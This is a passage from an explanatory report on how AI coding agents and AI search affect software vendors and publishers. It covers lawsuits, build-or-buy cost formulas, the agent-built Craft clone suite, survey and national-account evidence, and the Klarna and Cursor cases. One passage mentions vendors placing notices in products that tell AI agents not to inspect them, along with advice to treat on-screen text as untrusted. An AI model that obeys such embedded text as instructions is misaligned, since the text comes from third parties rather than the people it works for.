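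Few companies report both such sums and the revenue they lose to AI, so it is hard to tell whether the sums make up for the loss. Chegg comes close to reporting both. In 2025, its licensing income offset only about 4% of the revenue its academic business would otherwise have lost. Even if AI caused only half of that loss, licensing offset about 9% of the part due to AI.

Licensing works better for a company that never depended on website visits. The Reuters news agency has always sold its reports to other companies, so AI developers are extra customers.

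**Charges for crawling.** In 2025 Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, began letting some of them charge AI crawlers for each page. The right price is hard to set because it depends on how often the AI company uses the page, which only the AI company knows. Suppose a site earns 2 cents per visit, and an AI company collects a page once and uses it to answer questions that would have brought 40 visits. The site loses 80 cents, so a charge of 1 cent per page recovers almost none of it.

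Chegg sued Google in February 2025, arguing that Google used Chegg's content in AI Overviews to keep people on Google's pages (PC Gamer, *One educational company accuses Google's AI summary*). Google answered that overviews make people search more and send visitors to a wider range of sites. Penske Media, which publishes *Rolling Stone* and *Variety*, brought a similar case.

Judge Amit Mehta dismissed both suits on 30 September 2026, ruling that the claims "fail to get out of the starting gate" (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Judge dismisses Chegg, Penske antitrust suits over Google AI Overviews*). One problem was that the companies had no agreement with Google, only an "expectation" of traffic in return for their content (Rao, 2026, *Are AI Overviews killing websites?*). He acknowledged that publishers had suffered harm (Montti, 2026, *Judge Acknowledges Publisher Harm But Dismisses Google Antitrust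 Claims*), so the ruling isn't evidence that AI Overviews leave websites unharmed. Because these were antitrust cases, they also don't settle whether AI companies owe money under copyright law.

Copyright claims have led to at least one large payment. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, for downloading pirated copies. That case was about piracy, so a publisher whose pages are open to every crawler can't count on a similar payment.

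**Opt-out rules.** EU law lets copyright owners forbid commercial companies to mine their published work for data by saying so in machine-readable form. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting these refusals. Refusing Google's AI Overviews is harder because Google has used the same crawler for them as for ordinary search, so a publisher that blocks it also disappears from search. In December 2025 the European Commission opened an antitrust investigation into Google's use of publishers' content for AI. In January 2026 Britain's competition regulator proposed requiring Google to let publishers opt out of AI Overviews while staying in its search results.

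The right to refuse doesn't entitle a publisher to payment, and using it alone may achieve little. If one newspaper opts out, Google can still write an overview from other newspapers' reports, and people will still see that answer before the newspaper's link. The experiment in which clicks recovered hid the overviews completely, so a single publisher that opted out would recover far fewer clicks unless most of the others covering the same story also opted out.

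## Working out whether it is cheaper to build software than to buy it

A company can use a coding agent to replace software it rents, much as some of Tailwind's former customers probably use one instead of buying templates. In this build-or-buy decision, buying used to be the obvious choice for most customers, because a vendor can spread the cost of programming over thousands of customers and a company building for itself can't. Agents have made programming much cheaper, but a company that drops its subscription also takes on several other costs.

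### The costs on each side

Malo and colleagues list the costs in two formulas. Both cover one customer, one task and a fixed period, such as three years:

Cost of buying = price + integration + administration + lock-in

Cost of building = implementation + verification + migration + hosting + maintenance + expected failures

When a customer buys software, integration is the work of connecting it to the customer's other systems. Administration includes managing accounts and renewals, and lock-in is the cost of depending on a vendor that is hard to leave.

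When a customer builds a tool, implementation costs include AI model fees and staff time. Verification means checking that the tool does what the customer needs, and migration means moving data and people over from the old one. Hosting costs include model fees only if the finished tool uses AI when it runs, which a tool written by AI doesn't have to do. The expected cost of a failure is its probability multiplied by what it would cost.

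Malo and colleagues also include factors that are hard to price, such as convenience, control and trust, which can favour either choice. They leave failures out of the buying formula, although rented software breaks too. An analyst should therefore count only the failures that the customer's own tool would have beyond those of the rented software.

The formulas apply to a task rather than a whole product because few customers use everything in the product they rent. An office that pays for a professional image editor may only crop pictures, remove backgrounds and export files. A tool that does those three jobs can replace the editor there, while an advertising agency still needs the full product. Whether AI can rebuild all of Photoshop matters much more to Adobe than to that office.

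### A worked case

Suppose a company rents 50 seats of a program at $30 a month each and considers building a replacement for the one task its staff use it for. All the figures are invented. A day of staff time costs $800, and the two columns for building differ only in how much upkeep the tool needs.

| Cost over three years | Buy | Build, 1.5 days of upkeep a month | Build, half a day of upkeep a month |
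|---|---|---|---|
| Subscription | $54,000 | – | – |
| Model charges for writing the tool | – | $500 | $500 |
| Staff time for writing the tool | – | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| Checking | – | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Migration | – | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Hosting | – | $3,600 | $3,600 |
| Upkeep | – | $43,200 | $14,400 |
| Total | $54,000 | $61,300 | $32,500 |

Buying costs $1,080 per seat over three years, so building is cheaper for 57 or more seats if upkeep takes a day and a half a month, and for 31 or more if it takes half a day a month.

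The cost of coding has little effect on the result. Halving it would save $4,250, and the tool with the higher upkeep would still cost more than the subscription. Even if coding were free, that tool would be only $1,200 cheaper than the subscription, but cutting upkeep by one day a month would save $28,800. Building is cheaper for this company if upkeep takes less than about 1.25 days a month, but the company has to guess the upkeep before the tool exists.

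How long the company takes to recover the one-off costs of $14,500 also depends on upkeep. With half a day of upkeep, the tool costs $500 a month to run, compared with $1,500 for the subscription, so the company recovers the one-off costs in about 15 months. With a day and a half, it saves only $200 a month and needs about six years. Few companies can be sure they will still want the same tool by then.

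Failures add to the cost of building. If the tool has a 5% chance each year of a breakdown that costs $40,000, the expected cost over three years is $6,000. The cheaper tool then costs $38,500 and breaks even at 36 seats, so building still costs less than buying. But if the tool holds customer records and the failure is a leak costing $500,000, the expected cost is $75,000, more than the whole subscription. The upkeep and failure estimates are also linked, because a company that gets by on half a day of upkeep by skipping security updates raises its expected cost of failures.

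The case counts only the subscription price as the cost of buying. If looking after the subscription takes a quarter of a day a month more than looking after the company's own tool, buying costs another $7,200. The total is then $61,200, almost the same as the cost of the more expensive tool.

The company might also save less than the full subscription. If only 40 of the 50 people do the simple task and the other ten need the original program, it can cancel 40 seats and save $43,200, which still covers the cost of the cheaper tool. If only 25 do the simple task, it saves $27,000, which is not enough. Bundles can reduce the saving further. Duggan, a former IT contractor for design departments, recalls in *So all software is free as in money now?* (2026) that Adobe's whole suite once cost less than the two programs a customer needed. Replacing one of those programs would have saved the customer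 little or nothing.

The option to build can affect what the company pays even if it never uses it. At 50 seats, the cheaper tool costs the equivalent of $18 a seat each month, or $21 with the $40,000 failure included. A customer who can show the vendor that calculation has a good case for a discount. Malo and colleagues think vendors may face this pressure on prices before they lose any sales.

### Evidence on each cost

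Writing the first version of an application has become cheap. Vibe Code Bench, run by the testing company Vals AI, gives models a short description of a web application and up to five hours to build it. The nine recent models that Malo and colleagues selected scored between 86% and 92% in October 2026. The score is the average share of tests passed, and a test counts as passed if at least 90% of its steps work. Few of the applications may work completely. If an application faced 20 tests and had an independent 92% chance of passing each, it would pass all 20 only 19% of the time. Failures probably cluster in the harder applications, which would make the share that pass every test higher.

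The price of getting the same result from a model has also fallen quickly. On a set of 225 coding exercises from Aider, an open-source coding tool, the cheapest run that solved at least 60% cost $186.50 in December 2024 and $4.80 in August 2025. The cost per solved exercise fell from at most $1.38 to at most 4 cents. In the worked case, the same 39-fold fall in model charges would save $487 out of $61,300.

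Checking benefits less from these gains, because the tasks agents can complete reliably are much shorter than those they can sometimes complete. The evaluator METR measures tasks by how long they would take a skilled person. The best model in its series, released in April 2026, had a 50% chance of completing tasks of about 17 hours, though that is beyond the range METR can measure reliably. It had an 80% chance only on tasks of about three hours. Current agents have probably passed both figures, since the series ends in April 2026, but a customer still has to find out which attempts failed.

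Customers who know the work well can check the software more cheaply. Malo and colleagues describe a physicist who supervised an agent writing scientific software and spotted a physically invalid calculation, although the program had passed its numerical tests. Someone without that training would have accepted it. An accounts team that knows what its monthly report should add up to has the same advantage.

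Integration is harder for agents than writing a single application. In *SaaSBench* (2026), Ren, Zou and colleagues asked agents to build and deploy whole business systems from scratch, working in eight programming languages from requirements documents of about 4,400 lines. Even the strongest agents available in spring 2026 had severe difficulty, particularly with planning long jobs and getting the parts to work together. The test is harder than what most customers need to do, because a company replacing one task doesn't have to build the rest of the system around it.

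Klotz (2026) makes a similar distinction in *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited*. Agents do well when the requirements are clear, the tool is mostly self-contained and many similar programs already exist. They do worse when the rules aren't written down or when several systems have to keep consistent records.

Klotz doubts that companies will stop buying software, mainly because of upkeep. By a common rule of thumb, operating, maintaining and changing a program accounts for 60% to 80% of its lifetime cost. If the share is 70% and AI makes the first version free, the total falls by only 30%. In the worked example, hosting and upkeep make up 76% of the total for the more expensive tool and 55% for the cheaper one.

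The rule of thumb comes from books and papers published between 1980 and 2002, when people did all the maintenance. Klotz accepts that agents already do some bug-fixing and monitoring. If agents halved the cost of maintenance as well as making the first version free, the total cost would fall by 65%, and many more customers would find it cheaper to build than to buy.

The few measurements of upkeep are less encouraging. He and colleagues (2026), cited by Malo and colleagues, found that open-source projects sped up at first after adopting the AI coding tool Cursor, but their code stayed more complex. Complex code usually takes longer to change. In the worked case, if upkeep started at half a day a month and grew by half each year, the tool would cost $40,900 over three years and break even at 38 seats instead of 31.

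A customer can avoid most of the building by adopting a free program, but it then depends on the publisher to maintain it. Malo and colleagues looked for open-source alternatives to 12 commercial products and found up to 575, a third of them created after coding agents arrived in February 2025. In a smaller sample, the newer alternatives had a median of four contributors, compared with 167 for those from before ChatGPT. Older projects have had longer to attract contributors, so the gap may narrow. For now, a company that adopts a new program should assume it might have to do its own maintenance.

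The evidence on security is the weakest. Klotz cites a 2024 study by Tihanyi and colleagues that found exploitable weaknesses in over 62% of programs written by AI. The study came out before coding agents that test and revise their own work were in wide use, so the figure is a poor guide to tools built in late 2026. The cost of a weakness also depends on where the tool runs. The same flaw could be ruinous in a website that takes payments but only a nuisance in a program that renames files on one laptop.

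The product team at Lucid, a software company, looked at commercial tools for researching customer accounts and then built its own, called Archie, around Lucid's data. Lucid's account of the decision, published by its own subsidiary, mentions usage charges, code review, security work and uncertainty about who would maintain the tool. No one has checked whether Archie ended up cheaper.

### The Craft suite

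The most ambitious public attempt to copy commercial software with agents is ArtCraft's Craft suite. The company's developers created 12 free applications between 30 September and 7 October 2026. Seven target Adobe products, and the others target Word, Excel, PowerPoint, AutoCAD and the audio editor Pro Tools.

Malo and colleagues report that the code grew to 2.6 million lines, with more than 30,000 test functions, in 12 days of public development. At least 61% of the changes listed an AI model as co-author, most often Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Instructions in each project tell agents to work on their own and to ask a person only about licensing, publishing or secrets. More than 800 outsiders also submitted changes, so one developer and an agent did not do this work alone.

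The developers rated the applications a median of 50% ready for real work. These are some of the ratings:

| Application | Product it targets | Lines of code | Contributors | Readiness, by the developers' estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VectorCraft | Illustrator | 371,000 | 88 | 62% |
| WordCraft | Word | 155,000 | 45 | 60% |
| GridCraft | Excel | 114,000 | 40 | 50% |
| PhotoCraft | Photoshop | 443,000 | 225 | 45% |
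| CADCraft | AutoCAD | 146,000 | 29 | 38% |

PhotoCraft has the most code and the most contributors in the suite but is below the median. The amount of code an agent has written is evidently a bad measure of how close a tool is to replacing paid software.

*ArtCraft review* (Popular AI, 2026), a newsletter's hands-on test from 13 October, explains some of the gap. The developers first counted how many of Photoshop's features PhotoCraft offered. After users tried it, the developers began to rate readiness separately, and that score was much lower. The reviewers found PhotoCraft useful for basic and moderate editing, and VectorCraft good enough for ordinary jobs. The copies of After Effects and InDesign had many familiar commands but broke down in professional use. The reviewers' verdict on replacing Adobe was "not yet for most professional users".

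File formats caused much of the trouble. ArtCraft claims on its *PhotoCraft* page that the program can open and save 134 of 135 real Photoshop files without changing a byte. Popular AI nonetheless called Photoshop files the program's biggest weakness for professionals. Both can be right, because a program can pass ArtCraft's test by copying the parts of a file it doesn't understand back unchanged, even if it can't display or edit them. In *Software is over*, Downes (2026) reports that the suite's photo organizer couldn't import the raw files from his camera.

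In the terms of the formulas, the Craft suite reduces the implementation cost to zero for anyone who downloads it, but the user still bears the costs of verification, migration and maintenance. That may suit someone who makes posters at home. A design studio whose clients send Photoshop files would have to check every file it received, which would soon cost more than a subscription. An overall rating of 50% doesn't help either of them much, because each needs to know whether the suite can do their own task. Popular AI sensibly advises people to test it on copies of their actual projects before they cancel Adobe.

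The rest of the work may take longer than the first 12 days suggest. The main developer promoted the Adobe copies on Reddit by predicting roughly full parity with the originals within a month, then wrote on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, that they were "not anywhere close to ready", according to InfoQ's *Developer behind the AI-Built Adobe Clones* (2026). PhotoCraft's roadmap put the remaining work at 2,300 to 4,100 hours of agent time, which 20 agents working around the clock would finish in five to nine days. But that estimate could include only problems the developers knew about, and users had already found many others.

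The month ended in early November. On 12 November, gen-ai.news' *AI Ambition* (2026) reported that ArtCraft still had much, but not all, of Photoshop's functionality, and that chief executive Brandon Thomas saw the copy as a proof of concept for rebuilding other basic software. The project will probably not stay at 45%, though, because some of the applications had new releases almost daily in October.

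### What may protect vendors

Vendors argue that customers pay for much more than code, usually citing shared data, integrations, compliance, support and liability. Each of these also adds to the cost of building software. The argument is strong today for large systems, but AI agents weaken parts of it.

Programs that many people change at once, such as payroll or a customer database, are riskier to replace with home-made software because they hold shared data. If a home-made PDF tool fails, one person tries again, but an error in shared records affects everyone who relies on them. Klotz expects companies to keep buying these systems. But a company can save money without replacing the database, and Klotz also notes that AI makes it cheaper to build extensions on top of products like Salesforce. If most staff use a home-made extension and only a few log in to the original product, the vendor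 might keep the customer but sell it fewer seats, unless its contract charges for access through the extension.

A mature product comes with connections to many other programs, which a home-made tool lacks. Agents are good at writing a single connection, because the documentation is usually clear and thousands of examples exist. Keeping several systems consistent is harder, because it often requires people in different departments to agree on what a "customer" or an "order" is, and agents can't settle that for them.

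In regulated industries, compliance is a vendor's best protection against being replaced by in-house software. European rules for banks, critical infrastructure and medical devices require certificates and documents that established vendors have spent years preparing, and those vendors spread the cost over all their customers. An AI agent can draft the documents, but it can't certify its own work. Vendors have this protection only where the rules apply to the task. A bank's tool for booking meeting rooms, for example, may need little more approval than any other company's.

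Support means having someone to call when the program stops working. An agent that can find and repair a fault in minutes could replace much of that, and a customer that owns the code wouldn't have to wait for the vendor. But the customer needs at least one person who can direct the agent and judge the repair. Klotz argues that a company below a minimum level of this skill shouldn't build, however good the other numbers look. Companies that only buy software may not acquire the skill.

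Liability is a weak protection here for the same reason as with professional databases. AI companies disclaim responsibility for the code their models write, but software vendors often limit their own liability too. If the contract in the worked case capped damages at a year's fees, the vendor would owe at most $18,000 after a leak that cost the company $500,000. An analyst should read the contract before giving a vendor credit for taking on the risk.

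Some vendors may try to make copying harder by withholding technical guides or putting a notice in the product that tells agents not to inspect it. Malo and colleagues found no evidence that this works. Agents can operate a program through its screen and watch how it behaves, and AI companies advise treating text on the screen as untrusted rather than as an instruction. Poor documentation also annoys paying customers. The law could be a bigger obstacle, since it treats copying a program's code differently from writing a similar program. ArtCraft describes its applications as "clean-room" work, meaning the developers wrote them without using the original code, and press reports have raised legal questions about that description.

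Vendors can also use the same AI agents as their customers. Klotz thinks vendors will mostly spend the savings on new features rather than lower prices, which may not help them much with a customer who uses three features out of three hundred. New features also do little for large companies' core record-keeping systems, whose owners prefer a few careful changes a year.

A company that builds its own software still depends on a supplier, the AI company. Klotz considers this dependence lighter than dependence on a software vendor, since several firms sell comparable models and the customer keeps the code. But the AI company can see the code and the business rules in it, unless the customer runs an open model on its own machines and accepts weaker results.

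Klotz concludes that building makes most sense for simple utilities and for custom tools that give a company an edge over its competitors. He acknowledges that this edge won't last if every competitor can build such a tool cheaply. His analysis is theoretical and relies on what agents could do in early 2026. The order in which he expects products to become vulnerable is more likely to hold than his prediction of where the process will stop.

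## Checking whether customers have in fact stopped buying software

Sums like those in the last section show that some customers could save money by building a tool, but not how many have done it. A lot has to happen between an agent writing code and a vendor losing a sale. Developers have to write more code, the code has to become finished programs, some of those programs have to do the job of a paid product, people have to use them, and the users have to stop paying for the product. Malo and colleagues suggest what to measure at each step and what would count against it. The table adapts their list:

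| Step | Measure | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| More code | Changes that developers save on GitHub | No rise beyond the earlier trend |
| More programs | Releases, new packages, new apps in stores | No rise beyond the earlier trend |
| Programs aimed at paid products | Share of new projects that call themselves alternatives to a commercial product | The share stays flat |
| Use | Installs and downloads | Use stays negligible |
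| Fewer purchases | Software investment, surveys of buyers, installs of commercial products | No change in any of them |

The early steps have clearly happened, but the later ones mostly haven't shown up in public data. They may still be coming, or upkeep and integration may be stopping them. The public measures also miss two shortcuts. A company can build a private tool that never appears on GitHub, and an employee can ask a general assistant to do a job that used to need its own program.

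### From code to finished programs

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub between 2022 and 2026. They used public records and Microsoft's internal data to find when each developer first adopted an AI coding tool. They compared each adopter with a similarly active developer in the same week one year earlier. Comparing adopters with developers who appeared not to have adopted a tool at the time would have been less reliable, because many of those developers were probably using AI privately.

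The study covers autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that finish a task on their own. With all three in use, output was this many times its level without them:

| Output | Multiple |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of related changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
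| Releases (numbered versions for users) | 1.3 |

So coding activity, measured by commits, rose 180%, while releases rose only 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain this by the steps that still need people, such as reviewing changes and deciding what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the code that reaches a stage and the human effort at that stage, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. If people put in the same effort as before and the input to a stage becomes x times as large, their fitted values imply that its output becomes

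(0.75 × x⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

times as large. Autocomplete made developers write 3.28 times as many lines. Putting that through the formula five times, once for each later stage, gives a 9.1% rise in releases, close to the 10% that they measured. With unlimited free code the formula still gives only 9.5%. On this model, writing code faster can hardly raise releases any further, and agents managed 30% only because they also help with later stages. Releases could therefore speed up a lot if agents learn to do the reviewing too.

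Developers choose when to adopt a tool, and some may adopt one because they are starting a big project. As a check, Demirer and colleagues ran the same comparison on coding tools without AI, and found that adopters and their matches had been on similar paths beforehand. A bigger problem for build-or-buy questions is that a tool running on a company's own server may never have a numbered release. The study doesn't cover in-house software, so the 30% is weak evidence about it.

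### New programs and their users

More of the new programs target paid products. Malo and colleagues counted GitHub projects that describe themselves as an "open source alternative" and found 3.3 per 100,000 new projects in 2022 and 11.9 in the year to October 2026. Among projects that at least ten people had bookmarked, the rate rose from 91 to 290 per 100,000. However, a project's description is partly marketing, and the share of new projects on Hacker News presented as alternatives fell from 1.50% to 1.25%.

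The pattern across products roughly fits the cost comparison. All six open-source candidates to replace Screen Studio, a narrow screen-recording tool, appeared after coding agents arrived in February 2025, as did four of the five for Smallpdf. Nobody published a new candidate to replace QuillBot in that period, perhaps because any chatbot can rephrase text as QuillBot does.

Demirer and colleagues looked at use in four marketplaces: Apple's App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store for browser extensions, and SourceForge for desktop software. SourceForge showed little change. In the other three, releases grew or stopped shrinking:

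| Store | New apps a month, earlier | New apps a month, 2026 | New apps with almost no audience, over 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple App Store | 30,000–50,000 (2023 to early 2025) | about 100,000 | from 79% to 86% |
| Google Play | 42,000 (January 2025) | about 60,000 | rose by less |
| Chrome Web Store | 5,000 (2023) | about 13,000 | from 18% to 31% |

The last column is the share of apps that got fewer than 10 ratings (Apple), 100 downloads (Google) or 10 downloads (Chrome) in their first three months. Total use of each month's new apps over those three months was flat in the Apple and Google stores and continued to fall in the Chrome store.

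If people had swapped old paid apps for new free ones, total app use might have stayed the same, but use of the new apps would have risen. It didn't, so apps released after agents arrived weren't taking more users from older products than earlier new apps had.

Demirer and colleagues also argue that the extra apps didn't match people's tastes any better, because a growing share of new apps found no audience, but that doesn't follow. On the App Store, the share of new apps that found a small audience fell from 21% to 14%, so the number of such apps still rose if releases grew by more than half, and releases had about doubled by April 2026. More people may now have a niche app they like, even if the total hasn't changed.

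Use may have stayed flat because the extra apps are poor or because people can't find them among the rest, and the data also can't separate these explanations. Either way, the cost of programming doesn't seem to have kept people from using more apps. This is somewhat reassuring for a vendor whose customers come through an app store. It is much less reassuring for a vendor that sells to companies, because those customers already know what they need and can ask an agent to write it instead of searching a store.

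For programs that people use at work, Malo and colleagues took install counts from Homebrew, a tool many programmers use to install software on Macs. Notion, a program for shared notes and projects, has an open-source rival called AppFlowy. Postman, which programmers use to test connections between systems, has one called Bruno.

| Program | Installs in 2019 | Installs in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Notion | 6,140 | 60,782 |
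| AppFlowy | – | about 1,460 |
| Postman | 63,350 | 139,258 |
| Bruno | – | 75,820 |

Bruno is the one strong case of a free program gaining ground, with 54% as many installs as Postman. It is older than ChatGPT, and Malo and colleagues can't tell whether agents helped it later. If everyone who installed Bruno would otherwise have installed Postman, Postman would have had about 215,000 installs, so it lost at most 35% of them to Bruno. The true loss is probably smaller, since some people install both. Even a smaller loss could reduce Postman's income a lot if the people who left had paid plans.

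Install counts can't show whether customers have stopped buying software. They include free users, repeat installs and people who stopped using the program the next day. A team that moves from a paid plan to a free one keeps the program on its computers, so the count doesn't change.

### National figures on software spending

If companies were building instead of buying on a large scale, it should show in the American national accounts, which divide companies' investment in software into three types. Malo and colleagues give the first and last rows, and the middle one is what remains:

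| Share of US software investment | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Packaged software | 46.3% | 49.6% |
| Custom software from outside suppliers | 39.7% | 37.1% |
| Software built in-house | 14.0% | 13.3% |

Packaged software gained while in-house software lost, which is the opposite of what we would expect if AI were replacing paid software. Custom work lost the most. Some companies may be using agents for jobs they would once have given to a contractor, but the figures fit a general move towards packages just as well.

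This series could miss a real shift for several reasons. First, government statisticians value in-house software by what companies pay their developers. Suppose a company pays five developers $800,000 a year, and agents let them build ten tools a year instead of three. The accounts record $800,000 in both cases. If the company then lets one developer go, recorded in-house investment falls by about a fifth, although the company is building more than before. A tool that an accountant makes with an agent in an afternoon probably doesn't count at all.

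Early losses would also be too small to notice when the packaged share rose by more than three points. Suppose customers had dropped 2% of the packaged software they would otherwise have bought in 2025. Without those losses, the packaged share would have been about 50.1% instead of 49.6%.

Agents were also available for only about ten months of the period. And if the accounts class some AI products as packaged software, companies' spending on agents would raise the share that agents are supposed to reduce. The series is decent evidence that customers had not abandoned software in large numbers by the end of 2025, but it provides almost no evidence about narrow tools in 2026.

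### What buyers and developers say

Surveys can detect tools that companies build for their own use because researchers can ask directly about the decision to build rather than buy. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that the consultancy McKinsey ran in May and June. Of those who answered, 32% said that coding agents had let their organization skip at least one software purchase, either a whole product or a single feature, by building its own version.

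Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), which drew 30,903 responses from 169 countries, asked developers about in-house tools. Malo and colleagues report that 13,338 people who build in-house described what they build. The most common answers were small scripts (77.3%) and internal tools for their team (63.0%), and 18.6% said they were replacing paid vendors. In Retool's *Build vs. Buy Shift* (2026), 35% of teams said they had replaced at least one rented program with a custom build. Retool sells software for building internal tools, and all 817 respondents were its customers or users, so that figure describes the keenest builders.

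| | McKinsey | Stack Overflow | Retool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answered | People at organizations that regularly use AI | Developers who build in-house | Retool's customers and users |
| What counted | Deciding not to buy a product or feature | Building a tool to replace a paid vendor | Replacing a rented program with a custom build |
| Share | 32% | 18.6% | 35% |

The first two columns can differ even if buyers and developers both answer accurately, because McKinsey's respondents speak for a whole organization and Stack Overflow's speak about their own work. Suppose 100 companies each have ten developers who build in-house tools. In 32 of the companies, a project has replaced a paid product, and six of the ten developers worked on it. Then 32% of companies have replaced a product, but only 192 of the 1,000 developers, or 19%, would say they had.

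The two questions also cover different decisions. A company that decides not to buy a product might never have bought it anyway. Its decision doesn't raise any vendor's churn, though it could slow the vendor's new sales. McKinsey also asked specifically about agentic coding tools, whereas the 18.6% covers in-house software in general, so some of those developers may have replaced a vendor without using such tools.

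McKinsey's 32% leaves out organizations that don't regularly use AI, about 11% of the sample. Counting them as having skipped nothing would lower the figure to about 28%. The differences between industries are less reliable than the total. Technology had the highest share, at 41%, and the public and social sector the lowest, at 17%. Healthcare was second at 39%, but only 47 people answered for it, so chance alone could move that figure by 14 points.

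Neither survey measured spending. Suppose 100 companies spend $1 million each a year on software, and 32 of them skip one purchase. Vendors would lose 0.3% of the $100 million if each skipped purchase were a $10,000 tool, and 3.2% if each were a $100,000 system. McKinsey's result would be 32% in both cases, and skipping a $20-a-month product would count too. McKinsey also didn't ask whether the replacement still worked six months later.

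That last point matters because agents seem to do less of the work after launch. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67% of developers who use AI said they use it to write code in areas they know, but only 20% use it to deploy, run or troubleshoot live systems. Cost may also hold some builders back. EY (2026) polled at least 500 senior American executives and found that most were reconsidering their approach to AI because of token costs, even as many were developing their own software.

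The survey figures will be more useful as a baseline for later surveys. Malo and colleagues propose asking again by 2028 whether the share of in-house builders replacing paid vendors has risen above 18.6%. A better survey would also ask each buyer which product they dropped, what it cost, and what the replacement costs.

### Klarna and Cursor

The best-known example of a company dropping software vendors is Klarna, a Swedish buy-now-pay-later firm. In August 2024 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said on a conference call that it was giving up Salesforce and Workday, which sells personnel and finance software, as part of a plan to use fewer software providers. ITPro's *How is he doing this?* reports that he linked the decision to the firm's use of AI. Many people took this to mean that AI had replaced two of the biggest names in business software.

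Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, doubted it. He complained that Siemiatkowski "hasn't said where he's managing his data", according to the trade site Salesforce Ben.

Much of the replacement turned out to be other paid software. Four months after the call, Mitchell (2024) found in *Klarna Didn’t Replace Salesforce & Workday with AI* that Klarna had moved its personnel records to another software vendor, Deel, and was using a mix of outside and in-house tools in place of Salesforce. Siemiatkowski later said "we did not replace SaaS with an LLM". Klarna had built an internal system on a Neo4j database to bring scattered information together, and it kept using Slack, which belongs to Salesforce. In ITPro's *No, I don't think it is the end of Salesforce*, Siemiatkowski said he didn't expect other companies to follow Klarna.

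In June 2025 he said dropping Salesforce had saved about $2 million, according to MT Newswires' *Klarna Saved $2 Million by Severing Ties With Salesforce, CEO Says* (2025). It is unclear from the report whether that is a yearly figure or whether it is net of the cost of building the new system. If it is roughly what Klarna paid Salesforce in a year, about 230 customers of that size would have to leave to cut Salesforce's current revenue by 1%. Klarna had also reduced its staff by around 40% since 2022, so Salesforce would probably have lost many of its Klarna seats even if Klarna had stayed.

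Salesforce did lose Klarna as a customer, but this is weak evidence that AI replaces business software, because a good part of the spending seems to have moved to Deel, Neo4j and other vendors.

Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, is a clearer example. In December 2025 one of its executives, Lee Robinson, wrote that the company had replaced Sanity, a paid system for managing its website's content, with a setup it built from scratch. According to *Investors Panic Over Agentic AI*, Cursor now keeps its web pages in the kind of version-tracking system programmers use for code, and saves tens of thousands of dollars a year in fees. Knut Melvær of Sanity replied publicly that Sanity does things Cursor's setup can't easily copy, such as helping people collaborate.

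Both can be right, because Cursor is full of programmers who are happy to edit a web page as if it were code, while a newspaper's editors would probably hate it. Cursor also profits when people believe that agents can replace software, so it had a reason to try this and to write about it. The saving covers only fees, not the staff time spent building and maintaining the new system.

Smaller companies have done the same. PYMNTS's *SMBs Swap Pricey SaaS Contracts for AI-Built Apps* (2026) reports on five startups that dropped software contracts for apps they built with AI. Startups have few records to move and few people to retrain, so they should be the first to switch. With large companies, the more likely effect is slower growth for the software vendor. According to The Information's *Why the SaaSpocalypse Isn’t Over For Workday*, AI probably won't replace Workday completely but could limit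 its growth, as some of its customers already use AI agents.

Stories like these are a poor guide to how common replacement is, because companies that save money by building their own tool have a reason to publicize it, while those that try, fail and renew their subscription usually don't mention it.

### Price cuts without a cancellation

As the last section noted, a customer who could build a tool may get a discount without building it. The 50-seat company in that section pays $54,000 over three years for a program it could replace for $38,500, including the expected cost of a breakdown. At renewal, it can threaten to leave unless the vendor drops the price to $38,500. The threat is believable because the company would be better off leaving than paying the current price. The vendor does better to accept, because serving one more customer costs it little. It keeps the customer and all 50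 seats but loses 29% of its revenue from that account.

A similar company whose tool would need more upkeep faces a cost of $61,300. It would lose money by building, so its threat is a bluff. But the vendor can't see how much upkeep a customer's tool would need, and both companies can make the same threat in the meeting.

Suppose the vendor has to set one renewal price for everybody, and serving each customer costs it $10,800 over the three years. If it holds the price at $54,000, it earns $43,200 from each customer who stays but loses those who can really build a replacement. If it cuts the price to $38,500, it keeps them all and earns $27,700 from each. Holding the price earns more as long as fewer than about 36% of customers can build a replacement. Beyond that point, the vendor earns more by cutting the price for everyone, including customers who could never have built one. In this example,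 a vendor could keep its price stable for years and then cut it suddenly, even if agents had not improved much in between.

A vendor can bargain with each customer separately, so discounts would probably go first to customers with their own programmers, who can threaten to build a replacement. Long contracts delay these discounts, since a customer can only use that threat when its contract is up. Salesforce says it has been signing longer contracts, and delaying discounts may be part of the reason.

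The argument is sound, but there is little evidence for it. Malo and colleagues offer no data on discounts. Companies negotiate renewals in private, and published prices don't show what they actually pay. PYMNTS reports indirect evidence that vendors have begun to meter the access that customers' AI agents have to their software, and to charge by results. Both changes protect a vendor's income if customers buy fewer seats. They suggest that vendors are worried, but not that customers are paying less.

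A firm that negotiates software contracts for many clients could test this properly. It would compare how renewal prices per seat changed after coding agents arrived in February 2025 for products that are easy to rebuild, such as screen recorders, and for products that are hard to rebuild, such as payroll systems. The contracts would have to be of the same length and size, because customers also get discounts for committing to more years or seats. If prices fell by 15% for screen recorders and 5% for payroll systems, customers' ability to build their own could explain about 10 of those 15 points. Some of that could still come from cheap new rivals, who can use coding agents as well.

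## Reading a software company's accounts for signs of replacement

A vendor that loses seats or grants discounts at renewal will eventually report lower total revenue, but the drop can take a year or more to appear. Other figures usually change sooner.

### The order of the warning signs

New sign-ups tend to fall first, because prospective customers have no records to move or contract to wait out. This is why Chegg's retention could look excellent while the service shrank by half. Existing customers then stop adding seats, cut some at the next renewal and bargain over the price of the rest.

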